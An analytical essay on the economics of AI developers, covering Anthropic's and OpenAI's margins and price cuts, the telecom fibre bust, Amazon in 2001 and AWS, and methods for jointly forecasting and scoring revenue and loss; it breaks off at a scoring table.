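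Anthropic's margin has improved. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* puts it at −94% in 2024 and about 40% in 2025, and says serving costs were higher than expected. Sevilla and colleagues report that Anthropic itself projected around 40% in mid-December 2025. According to the filing, serving cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.28 billion, a margin of 85%. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo treats that margin as an answer to people who doubted that AI companies could make money from their models.

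Kahn reports that this serving cost was 135% higher than a year earlier, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, which gives a margin of about 12%. Over the following year, Anthropic's revenue grew 14 times while its serving cost slightly more than doubled. Fuller servers, more efficient models and a shift to customers who pay by the token could all have contributed, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

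Outside analysts underestimated Anthropic's gross margin. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) used compute data to estimate a margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion and its compute bill, including research, was $5.6 billion, so the margin would have been 52% even if all of that compute had gone to customers.

Anthropic's 85% margin is high partly because the company books its cloud partners' share of sales as a marketing cost. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of first-half revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). If the partners kept 20% of those sales, counting their share as a cost of serving customers would lower the margin to about 75%, still more than double OpenAI's adjusted margin for 2025.

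Anthropic's gross profit for the first half of 2026 was $13.9 billion, enough to cover the $9.7 billion that Kahn gives for research. That research figure probably includes staff as well as at most $6.5 billion of compute. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million because it spent about $4.9 billion more, mostly on marketing and administration. By the test that Sevilla and colleagues applied to GPT-5, Anthropic's models were earning back their research costs.

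Revenue per dollar of compute, including research compute, is a broader measure of Anthropic's efficiency. Lorica puts it at about 40 cents in early 2025, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it below 70 cents at the end of that year. Lorica's figure for the second quarter of 2026 is $2.08. It fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when Anthropic rented expensive compute at short notice and cut some of its prices.

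### How fast are prices falling?

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Dubach cites Epoch AI's finding that it falls by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range from 9 to 900 depending on the task. Dubach's own example shows a slower fall. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it came out in early 2023. By March 2026, an open-weight model, which any company can run because its developer publishes the files, could match GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions for under $0.10. A 300-fold fall over three years is a factor of about 6.7 a year.

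Open-weight models are also much cheaper than Claude or ChatGPT. In March 2026, Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Qwen 3.5 Flash, while Anthropic charged $3.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alibaba's own tests showed a related Qwen model matching Sonnet on some benchmarks, though companies choose which results to publish. Competition has since grown stronger. Sacra notes that in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, which American providers offer with guarantees that customers' data stays in the United States.

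Anthropic's prices have fallen far more slowly than these figures imply. Its current Sonnet model costs $2 per million input tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.5. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that cheaper new model versions and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. If customers had used the models just as much without these price cuts, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion. This means average prices fell 3.4% in one quarter, or about 13% a year.

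The two rates differ because Epoch AI follows the price of a fixed level of performance, while Anthropic's customers keep moving to better models. Someone who still wanted only GPT-4's abilities could buy them for almost nothing, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from people who want something newer. A forecaster who applied a 50-fold annual price fall to Anthropic's sales would have predicted a collapse in its revenue.

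A small price cut can turn a profit into a loss when a company is close to breaking even. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, slightly less than the revenue it estimates it gave up through lower prices. If customers would have used the models just as much at the old prices, Anthropic would have made a tiny profit without the price cuts. Some customers probably used Claude more because it was cheaper, though, and the estimate doesn't measure how much more.

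### How much more must customers use?

Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and a serving cost of 25, as in the worked example, and then halves its price. If customers respond by using 2.4 times as many tokens, revenue rises to 120, but serving cost rises to 60 and gross profit falls from 75 to 60. If each token also becomes 30% cheaper to serve, the serving cost is 42 and gross profit is 78, slightly above the original 75.

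The last column of the table subtracts the worked example's other costs of 95.

| Case | Revenue | Serving cost | Gross profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | 100 | 25 | 75 | loss of 20 |
| Half price, 2.4 times the usage | 120 | 60 | 60 | loss of 35 |
| Same, with each token 30% cheaper to produce | 120 | 42 | 78 | loss of 17 |
| Same as the second case, but with the extra usage on compute at twice the cost | 120 | 95 | 25 | loss of 70 |

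In the half-price case with no cost savings, revenue beats the forecast by 20% and the loss is 75% larger than forecast, even though the developer spends nothing extra on research. The developer earns an extra 20 and spends an extra 35 on serving, so v alone is 1.75 in the v + k rule.

If the developer has to rent compute at twice its usual cost, each extra token costs as much to produce as it brings in at the new price, so gross profit falls to 25 however much usage grows. Cutting prices during a compute shortage is therefore especially expensive. Anthropic had both modest price cuts and $5.0 billion of short-term compute in its third quarter.

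To keep its gross profit unchanged, a developer needs usage to rise to this multiple of its old level:

usage multiple = (1 − s) ÷ (p − s × c)

Here s is the old serving cost per dollar of revenue, p is the new price as a fraction of the old one, and c is the new cost of producing a token as a fraction of the old one. If s is 0.25 and the developer halves its price, usage has to triple to keep gross profit level. If producing a token also becomes 30% cheaper, usage has to rise to only 2.3 times its old level. Revenue stays level if usage doubles. So if token costs don't fall and usage grows to between two and three times its old level, the developer's revenue rises while its gross profit falls.

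The required usage depends heavily on the starting margin. The next table shows what happens when the price halves.

| Starting point | Serving cost per $1 of revenue | Usage needed, same cost per token | Usage needed, cost per token down 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $0.15 | 2.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Worked example | $0.25 | 3 times | 2.3 times |
| OpenAI, 2025, audited accounts | $0.57 | No amount is enough | 4.3 times |
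| OpenAI, 2025, adjusted measure | $0.67 | No amount is enough | About 11 times |

After halving its price, a developer with OpenAI's 2025 margins could not recover its gross profit by selling more unless its costs also fell. But free users account for much of OpenAI's serving cost, and a price cut for businesses wouldn't increase free usage, so the adjusted measure overstates the cost of extra usage. The cost of serving paying customers is probably closer to that in the worked example. If it was $4.5 billion in 2025, or about 34 cents per dollar of revenue, usage would have to rise to about 4 times its previous level to make up for the halved price, or 2.5 times with the 30% saving.

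Usage seems to rise when prices fall, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. Axios reported in early 2026, using data from the expenses company Ramp, that businesses' total spending on AI was rising as token prices fell. Usage therefore grew more than enough to offset the effect of lower prices on revenue. This doesn't show that gross profit held up, and price cuts may not have caused the growth, since models also became more useful over the same period.

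Cheap models can attract heavy use without earning much revenue. OpenAI has cut prices sharply to attract developers, according to Sacra. In one week of August, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that token counts do not measure spending.

### Do new models hold their prices?

Falling prices may matter less if customers will pay for the best model available and a developer can keep making better ones. Lorica and Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, both report that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Azhar, who founded Exponential View, thinks new models drive the company's growth and that it looks able to become reliably profitable. Bratton and Holmes, in *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as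 Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*, had already described customers accepting its prices.

The average price a developer earns per token can rise even while the price of each model falls. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, so a customer who moves up pays more even though Anthropic has cut the prices of its cheaper models. Anthropic's 85% margin would also be very hard to explain if open-weight models had already forced its prices down close to its costs.

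Dubach takes the opposite view, because a business can switch models by changing two lines of code. Some customers do switch. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract software, shifted much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on an open-weight model from Moonshot. But these customers are unusual, since both sell their own AI products and have engineers who can compare models closely.

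The evidence so far suggests that the newest models hold their prices, at least for Anthropic in 2026. But a developer has to keep releasing new models to maintain those prices, which is expensive. Lorica argues that each costly generation has to attract enough new demand to pay for itself, and that cutting research might raise margins for a while but would give competitors an opening. A high gross margin therefore overstates how much a developer could earn by selling only its existing models. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, the models that bring in most of its revenue would no longer be new, and they would have to compete with cheaper alternatives that had caught up.

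## What happened in telecoms, online retail and cloud computing?

Companies in other industries have also bought expensive capacity before they knew what customers would pay for it. In the late 1990s American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers could use, and some of the largest went bankrupt. Early in 2001 bond analysts warned that Amazon was running out of cash, but it made its first net profit at the end of that year. Amazon cut its cloud computing prices for years, and when it first reported that business's results separately, in 2015, the business was making a profit, which many analysts had not expected. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports that financial analysts already compare AI spending with the fibre boom.

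### Telecoms, 1996 to 2002

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 12.5 each year. *Growth in the "New Economy"* reports that the department took the estimate from another company's white paper and attributed it to UUNET, the internet arm of the phone company WorldCom. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, later concluded that UUNET's executives had usually been describing the capacity of UUNET's own network, not the traffic on the whole internet, as he explained to a mailing list of network engineers in *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010).

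The claim had been roughly true for a short time. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimate that traffic on American backbones, the internet's main long-distance links, grew from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling about every 112 days. From 1997 traffic went back to doubling about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s, and by the end of 2000 it was between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month.

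Investors and executives went on using the old rate. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand. Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that this claim was easy to check. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Each of 500 million internet users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, though most had modems that could carry at most 28,000.

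The carriers, the companies that own long-distance networks, made a second mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to all their traffic. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* gives a breakdown of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997 and the growth rate of each part. The table shows what those rates imply over the next four years, starting from a total of 100.

| Type of traffic | End of 1997 | Yearly growth | End of 2001 | End of 2001, if internet traffic had doubled every 100 days |
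|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 | about 250,000 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45 | 40% | 173 | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 | 66 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **about 400** | **about 250,000** |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's own figure. Over the same four years, carriers laid five times as many miles of fibre, and new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500 times. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, as forecast, demand would have grown 2,500 times and exceeded even that capacity. The building made sense under that forecast, which few people checked.

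Extra capacity did not create much extra traffic. JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998 and announced that usage had risen quickly. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily figures that traffic had grown by less than a third.

Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more traffic on it costs very little, so a carrier with empty fibres gains from a sale at almost any price. When many carriers have empty fibres, they undercut each other. If traffic doubles while the price per unit falls by 60%, revenue falls by 20%. Odlyzko reported in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* (2002) that traffic was still doubling every year while overcapacity undermined revenues. Prices per unit had been falling even before the crash. WorldCom's revenue from business internet connections rose 56%, from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $2.5 billion in 2000, while traffic on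 American backbones about doubled. If WorldCom's traffic grew at the same rate, it earned about 22% less per unit.

Traffic was a poor guide to revenue. American mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion in 2000 while carrying roughly 1,500 terabytes of calls a month. Internet access brought in less than $25 billion on at least 13 times as much traffic.

### Global Crossing and WorldCom

Global Crossing built a fibre network that linked 27 countries. On 29 August 2001 it reaffirmed its forecast of $6.4 billion to $6.9 billion in "cash revenue" for the year (Global Crossing, 2001). It expected $4.4 billion to $4.5 billion of this to come from services, and most of the rest from selling other carriers long-term rights to use its cables. In October the company warned that these sales had fallen sharply. It put third-quarter revenue at about $1.2 billion, according to Lightwave's *Global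 Crossing and Asia Global Crossing discuss merger, management changes*. The actual figure was $999 million, about 40% below the quarterly average that the August forecast implied.

Global Crossing expected its loss to grow by almost as many dollars as its revenue fell. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reported in November that the company had lost $16 million before interest, tax and depreciation in the third quarter. The company forecast a fourth-quarter loss of $150 million to $175 million on revenue of $825 million to $850 million. At the middle of those ranges, revenue would fall by about $160 million and the loss would grow by nearly $150 million, or about 91 cents for each dollar of lost revenue.

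That autumn, Global Crossing's finance chief said the company had enough cash to survive, eWeek's *Global Crossing CFO* reports. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. It then cut planned capital spending outside Asia from $3.2 billion to $200 million, according to Internet News' *Ax Drops On Global Crossing Assets*, but it had already paid for the network.

WorldCom's failure involved accounting fraud. In June 2002 the company disclosed that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment, which spread them over later years and turned losses into reported profits. It filed for bankruptcy the next month. Critics also alleged that Global Crossing had swapped capacity with other carriers so that both sides could book a sale. In February 2002 Global Crossing postponed its annual results (Olavsrud, 2002, *Global Crossing Delays Reporting Results*).

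The fraud and the forecast error were separate problems. WorldCom's false accounts hid losses from investors, but the fibres would have been empty even if the accounts had been honest. Odlyzko's evidence of overbuilding came largely from traffic statistics, which accounting fraud could not alter. Global Crossing missed its August forecast even on its own flattering measure of revenue. If some of its earlier sales were swaps, the fraud may have made the forecast worse, because the company was projecting growth from sales that never brought in money.

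Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising after the crash. Mobile phone companies were booming, local phone companies were stable, and long-distance carriers were losing money on voice calls while their data sales grew. The crash hit the companies that had supplied and financed the overbuilding. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate of $150 billion spent on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

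### Amazon in 2000 and 2001

Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, first warned about Amazon in June 2000. Over 13 quarters, the company had taken in about $2.9 billion in revenue and raised about $2.8 billion from investors, according to *Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000). Amazon's spokesman called the warning "pure hogwash", and the shares fell 19% that day.

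Share analysts were forecasting revenue at the same time, and their forecasts were close. Mary Meeker of Morgan Stanley forecast that Amazon would sell $600 million in the second quarter of 2000 and $650 million in the third. Actual sales were $578 million and $638 million, 4% and 2% lower.

In February 2001, *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* (Suria, Tung and Kim, 2001) forecast Amazon's results for the whole year in detail. Amazon had just published its own forecast in *Fourth Quarter 2000 Pro Forma Operating Loss Improves*. The table compares both forecasts with the results Amazon (2002) reported. The operating loss is Amazon's "pro forma" measure, which leaves out stock pay, restructuring and the falling value of companies it had bought. It is similar to the adjusted losses that AI developers publish.

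| Amazon, 2001, $ million | Suria and colleagues | Amazon's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3,400 | 3,310 to 3,590 | 3,122 |
| Gross profit | 759 | — | 799 |
| Other operating costs | 960 | — | 844 |
| Operating loss, pro forma | 201 | about 130 to 250 | 45 |
| Cash and securities at year-end | 125 | over 900 | about 1,000 |

Amazon's sales grew by 13%, well below the 20% to 30% it had forecast, but its loss was less than a quarter of what the Lehman analysts expected. The loss was smaller because costs were $433 million below the Lehman forecast, while sales were only $278 million below it. None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's forecasts has overestimated both revenue and the loss.

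Most of a shop's costs fall when it sells less. Amazon spent about three-quarters of its revenue on the goods it sold, and it didn't have to buy goods that nobody ordered, so losing a dollar of sales cost it only about 25 cents. It also cut 1,300 jobs, and its finance chief said it would add no new warehouse capacity in 2001, according to Publishers Weekly (2001). Its spending on fulfilment (storing, packing and handling orders) fell by 10% during the year, although sales rose.

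The effect is clearest in the third quarter. Amazon (2001) reported sales of $639 million, against $638 million a year earlier, while its operating loss fell 60% to $27 million. In the fourth quarter it made a net profit of $5 million. According to Internet News' *Amazon Makes Some Real Money*, analysts had on average expected a pro forma loss of 7 cents a share on revenue of $1.01 billion. Amazon made a pro forma profit of 9 cents a share on $1.12 billion. Including the costs that the pro forma measure leaves out, it still had an operating loss of $412 million for the whole year.

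Suria's forecast of cash was the furthest off. The Lehman analysts expected cash and securities to fall by $975 million over the year, about $550 million of it from paying suppliers and other bills sooner, holding more stock, and similar changes. Without those changes, their forecast would have left Amazon with about $680 million. They thought suppliers would lose confidence and ask for their money earlier, which did not happen. The error did not come from the size of the loss, since Amazon's own forecast allowed for one about as large.

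The analysts said they had "very little confidence" in their figures more than six months ahead, and they listed what would prove them wrong, including sharp cost cuts and new money from investors. Amazon did cut its costs. The warning may have contributed to those cuts, in which case it was useful even though the forecast was wrong, but nobody can show what Amazon would have done without it.

Amazon may also have been lucky with its timing. It raised $681 million from a bond sale in February 2000, a month before internet companies' share prices peaked, and by early 2001 such a sale would have been very hard. Knowledge at Wharton reported in 2000 that Suria thought Amazon might already have gone out of business without that money. Without the sale, Amazon would have started 2001 with about $400 million in cash and securities, much of it needed to pay suppliers for the Christmas season.

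### Amazon Web Services before 2015

Amazon began renting computers and storage to other businesses through Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006. By 2015 AWS had cut its prices more than 40 times and spent billions of dollars on data centres. Until then Amazon had reported AWS's sales under "other" and had given no profit figure, and AP's *Amazon's Web Services Boosts 1Q Revenue* notes that outsiders couldn't tell whether AWS was making money.

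In April 2015 Amazon published separate accounts for AWS for the first time. AWS's revenue for the quarter was $1.57 billion, in line with analysts' expectations, according to Fox Business' *Amazon's Quarterly Revenue Rises 15%, Shares Soar*. Its operating profit was $265 million. Several analysts had expected a loss, according to a BBC analysis reposted in Midtown Blogger's *Amazon reports a $57m loss in the first quarter* (2015). Amazon as a whole reported an operating profit of $255 million, so its other businesses together lost about $10 million.

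These forecasts are harder to score than Suria's, because the reports don't name the analysts or give their figures. They were also estimates of past results. Analysts could work out AWS's revenue fairly well from the "other" line, but they had to guess its costs, and they seem to have taken price cuts and heavy building as signs of a loss. PitchBook made a similar mistake when it greatly underestimated Anthropic's gross margin before the company published its prospectus.

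AWS's revenue rose 49% in a year, but its profit rose only from $245 million to $265 million, and its operating margin fell from 23% to 17%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon breaks out AWS figures in Q1 results* (2015). For each extra dollar of revenue, AWS's costs rose by about 96 cents. That is close to Anthropic's 92 cents in the third quarter of 2026, excluding its donation charge. Price cuts and the cost of servers that AWS had installed for future customers probably explain part of the rise in costs relative to revenue.

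AWS earned $660 million in 2014 and had nearly $7 billion of assets, according to InvestorPlace's *Amazon Cloud*. Because it had to buy so much equipment, it could have used more cash than it took in even while making a profit. Amazon's other businesses and its lenders could cover any shortfall.

Amazon's managers didn't forecast the company's profit much better than outsiders did. In April 2015, they expected the next quarter's operating result to be between a $500 million loss and a $50 million profit (Fortune, 2015). Amazon then announced surprise profits for that quarter and the one after it.

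### How far do the comparisons hold for AI?

The investment manager Payden warns in an essay that investors too readily compare AI to railways and the dot-com boom, and cites the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong on how historical analogies mislead. The three cases above differ from AI developers, and from each other, in ways that affect both revenue and losses.

Fibre lasts much longer than chips. Carriers could send 100 times as much data through the same fibre by replacing the equipment at each end, so every improvement in that equipment added to the glut. A developer can't upgrade an old AI chip this way, and it eventually becomes too expensive to run compared with newer ones. Odlyzko found in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the surplus of network equipment was milder than that of fibre, partly because the equipment became obsolete. A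 surplus of AI chips should therefore end sooner than the fibre glut did, but its owners would have less time to wait for customers.

How long a surplus lasts also depends on how fast demand grows. Laser Focus World cites an estimate, made after the crash, that traffic used 5% to 15% of the capacity of the internet's backbones. If traffic doubled every year, it would fill them in three to four years. Growth has since slowed. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) found that traffic at the exchange points where networks connect grew by 23% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. At 17% a year, the same backbones would take 12 to 19 years to fill. A developer with twice the compute it needs would take one year to use it all if demand doubled annually and more than four years if demand grew by 17% a year, by which time many of its chips would be old.

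Odlyzko pointed out that carriers were selling undersea capacity on 25-year contracts when yearly doubling made such a contract useful for only about three years. Several of the AI developers' compute deals run for five to ten years, and whether they are a good bargain depends on whether the supplier has to provide newer chips during that time.

AI developers have customers who pay for what they use, and in 2026 Anthropic had too little compute, whereas the telecom carriers had mostly empty fibres and a forecast of demand. That forecast began with real growth in 1995 and 1996, and the mistake was to assume that the growth would last. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, doubling about every 96 days. Growth had already slowed by the autumn, and a forecaster who had extended the spring's rate through 2027 would have made the same mistake.

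The type of customer also matters. A third of Global Crossing's revenue came from selling capacity, mainly to other carriers, and those carriers stopped buying when their own forecasts proved wrong. An AI developer faces a similar risk if its revenue comes from start-ups that pay with investors' money.

A company loses less profit when its revenue falls if some of its costs fall too. Amazon lost about 25 cents of profit for each dollar of sales it lost in 2001, while Global Crossing expected to lose about 91 cents. At Anthropic's margins in the first half of 2026, each dollar of lost revenue would reduce its profit by about 75 cents in the short run, after allowing for its cloud partners' share. Anthropic's high gross margin makes it look safer than Amazon was in 2001, but it also means Anthropic would lose more profit for each dollar of lost revenue.

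OpenAI's losses are also much larger relative to its revenue than Amazon's were. Amazon's pro forma operating loss was 11% of sales in 2000, the year before it cut its costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss was 109% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI could not reach a profit with the fairly modest cuts that gave Amazon a small one.

**Debt.** Global Crossing's lenders took much of the loss. GlobalCapital's *Global Crossing Plummet Continues* reports that one of its bonds had fallen to 15 cents on the dollar by the autumn of 2001. Caslon cites an OECD estimate that foreign buyers paid about $4 billion for more than $30 billion of American-owned telecoms infrastructure abroad between 2000 and 2004. The cables kept working under new owners, who could charge less because they had paid so little. Amazon owed about $2 billion in convertible bonds, but the largest was not due until 2009, so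 it needed only enough cash for the interest. AWS could rely on its parent company. AI developers rent much of their compute from companies that have borrowed to build it, so a developer's failure could hurt those companies' lenders.

One carrier's bandwidth was much like another's, so a business had little reason to pay more for Global Crossing's. Leaving AWS was slow and expensive, because customers stored their data with Amazon and built their software around its services. AI models fall somewhere between the two. Dubach points out that a business can change models by altering two lines of code, which makes models look like bandwidth. But customers' willingness to pay Anthropic's prices suggests that they still see real differences between models. If those differences disappeared, prices could fall as they did in telecoms, even while usage kept growing.

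### Is there a base rate?

The table lists the forecasts that can be compared with results. Global Crossing's forecasts come from its October warning, which gave only an upper limit for profit.

| Case | Revenue: forecast, result | Profit: forecast, result |
|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing, third quarter of 2001 | about $1.2bn, $1.0bn | Well under $100m before interest, tax and depreciation, loss of $16m |
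| Amazon, 2001, Lehman Brothers | $3.4bn, $3.1bn | Loss of $201m, loss of $45m |
| Amazon, fourth quarter of 2001, average of analysts | $1.01bn, $1.12bn | Loss of 7 cents a share, profit of 9 cents |
| AWS, first quarter of 2015 | As expected, $1.57bn | Loss expected by several analysts, profit of $265m |

In all three rows for Amazon and AWS, the percentage error was larger for profit than for revenue, and in two of them a forecast loss turned out to be a profit. Forecasts of OpenAI's cash burn and Anthropic's quarterly profit were also further off than forecasts of their revenue. Larger errors in profit or cash burn than in revenue are the one pattern that most of the cases support, and the pattern follows partly from arithmetic. The direction of the errors varied, with Global Crossing's results well below analysts' expectations and profit at Amazon and AWS better than forecast.

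We can't tell from these cases how often companies like these survive, because people remember them for how they ended. Amazon is famous because it survived, and Global Crossing is well known mainly because it collapsed. Someone who picked an online retailer at random in 1999 would probably have picked one that failed. Suria and colleagues listed ten Amazon partners that had failed or done badly by early 2001, including Pets.com and Living.com, which had gone bankrupt. That list isn't a representative sample either, because the analysts were collecting reasons to doubt Amazon.

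Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom and bust make sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation at the time. Few of those changes have a close counterpart in AI, which is another reason for caution. A usable base rate would need a list of companies chosen without regard to their outcomes. The list could include every American company that in 1999 had raised more than $1 billion and had losses exceeding half its revenue, and record what happened to each one's sales, losses and lenders over the next five years.

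## How can revenue and losses be forecast together?

A median forecast is the value that a forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Separate medians for a company's revenue and loss don't give the chance of any combination of results. Suppose the medians are revenue of 100 and a loss of 20, as in the worked example. The chance that both results exceed their medians could be zero, if the loss exceeds 20 only when revenue falls below 100, or as high as 50%, if the loss exceeds 20 whenever revenue exceeds 100.

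A joint forecast gives a probability to each combination of revenue and loss. It also contains conditional forecasts, such as a forecast of the loss at a given level of revenue. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that revenue beats its forecast and a 30% chance that revenue and loss are both higher than forecast. If revenue beats its forecast, the chance that the loss is also higher than forecast is 30 divided by 50, or 60%.

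### Correlation and the chance of a very large loss

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 they always rise and fall together in a fixed proportion, and at −1 one always falls as the other rises. Because the loss is costs minus revenue, its uncertainty depends on the correlation between revenue and costs. If costs rise when revenue rises, the changes partly cancel and the loss stays closer to its forecast.

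Suppose a forecaster expects revenue of 100 and costs of 120. Both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30, so each has about a two-thirds chance of landing within 30 of its forecast. If ρ is the correlation between them, then:

standard deviation of the loss = √(30² + 30² − 2 × ρ × 30 × 30)

With no correlation, the standard deviation of the loss is 42.4. A loss of 70 is 50 more than expected, or 1.18 standard deviations, so the chance of a larger loss is 12% under a normal distribution. The table repeats the calculation for two other correlations.

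| Correlation of revenue and costs | Standard deviation of the loss | Chance of a loss above 70 | Chance that revenue and loss both exceed forecast | Expected result if revenue is 70 | Expected result if revenue is 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 52.0 | 17% | 8% | loss of 65 | profit of 25 |
| 0 | 42.4 | 12% | 12.5% | loss of 50 | profit of 10 |
| +0.8 | 19.0 | 0.4% | 20% | loss of 26 | loss of 14 |

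The separate forecasts of revenue, costs and loss have the same medians in every row, but a loss above 70 is about 40 times as likely in the first row as in the last.

In all three rows, higher revenue still reduces the expected loss, because revenue and costs are equally uncertain. The expected loss rises with revenue only if costs rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of sales, as in the v + k rule. In a forecast, the expected rise in costs per extra dollar of revenue is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of costs and divided by that of revenue. If the standard deviation of costs were 60 and the correlation +0.8, costs would rise by $1.60 for each extra dollar of revenue. The expected loss at revenue of 130 would then be 38, and the chance that revenue and loss both exceed their forecasts would be 32%. OpenAI's 2026 looks more like this case, with about $5 of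 extra spending for each extra dollar of revenue.

### Why costs may rise or fall with revenue

Strong sales tend to raise costs, because developers spend more on serving customers, reinvest more and can raise money more easily. This increases the correlation between revenue and costs. A late data centre also increases it, by reducing sales and rent together. Committed compute pulls the correlation towards zero, because the bill is the same whatever the sales.

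Some events raise costs while reducing revenue. If compute runs short across the industry, its price rises and developers have to turn customers away. If a model disappoints, sales can fall and the company may spend more on its successor. In a price war, a developer may earn less from each customer while spending more on marketing to keep them.

The correlation between revenue and costs may change sign when funding runs short. While investors are willing to provide money, good sales lead to more spending, so the correlation is positive. If sales disappoint and investors become cautious, the developer still owes its committed compute payments, suppliers may ask for deposits or earlier payment, and lenders may charge more interest. Cash costs then rise as revenue falls, making the correlation negative. If the developer later renegotiates its contracts or closes projects, its costs fall along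 with its sales and the correlation becomes positive again.

A forecaster who estimated the correlation from years of easy funding might use +0.8 and put the chance of a loss above 70 at 0.4%. If the correlation fell to −0.5 when funding ran short, the true chance would then be at least 17%, and probably more, because revenue would already be below forecast.

### Deriving both results from the same scenarios

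A forecaster can avoid guessing the correlation between revenue and losses by forecasting the things that cause it. For an AI developer, the main ones are demand, price, the serving cost of each unit of usage, committed compute and the reinvestment rate. The forecaster gives each a range of probable values, and a computer draws one value from each range and calculates the resulting revenue and loss. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the forecast probability of a given combination of revenue and loss is the share of runs that produced it.

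The table shows four possible draws, based on the worked example. Usage and price are given as multiples of their forecast values, and other costs stay at 35.

| Scenario | Usage | Price | Serving cost per unit | Committed compute | Reinvestment rate | Revenue | Costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25 | 60 | — | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Boom, heavy reinvestment | 1.5 | 0.9 | 30 | 60 | 0.8 | 135 | 168 | 33 |
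| Successful price cut | 1.6 | 0.75 | 20 | 60 | 0.2 | 120 | 131 | 11 |
| Rival takes customers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 25 | 60 | 0 | 72 | 115 | 43 |
| Data centre opens late | 0.8 | 1.0 | 25 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 95 | 15 |

In the boom, serving the extra customers costs 1.5 × 30, or 45, and the developer reinvests 80% of its extra 35 in revenue, or 28. Adding 60 of committed compute and 35 of other costs brings total spending to 168. The four scenarios after the forecast cover every combination of revenue and loss above or below forecast.

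The five values drawn for each scenario should be correlated. High demand tends to make rented compute more expensive, so a scenario with high usage should usually have a high serving cost too. A low price should usually go with higher usage. If the forecaster draws the values separately, too many scenarios will combine high usage with cheap compute, and the forecast will understate the chance of high revenue with a large loss.

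Anthropic's prospectus gives its committed spending for the next twelve months, and its serving cost for a recent half-year is public. The reinvestment rate is harder to forecast than these inputs because it is a management decision that depends partly on what competitors do.

The forecaster should publish the probability of each of the four combinations and the range of losses at a few levels of revenue, such as 70, 100 and 130. The chance that the loss exceeds the company's available cash is also useful to lenders. Averages alone would not show these results. The five scenarios in the table average about 101 in revenue and about 24 in losses, both close to forecast.

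### Scoring a joint forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number, so that people can compare forecasters. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

The logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse ones score further below zero. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Metaculus uses this score, while the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities.

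Suppose Ann expects a developer to keep to its budget whatever it sells, and Ben expects its spending to follow its sales.

| Result | Ann's probability | Ben's probability | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
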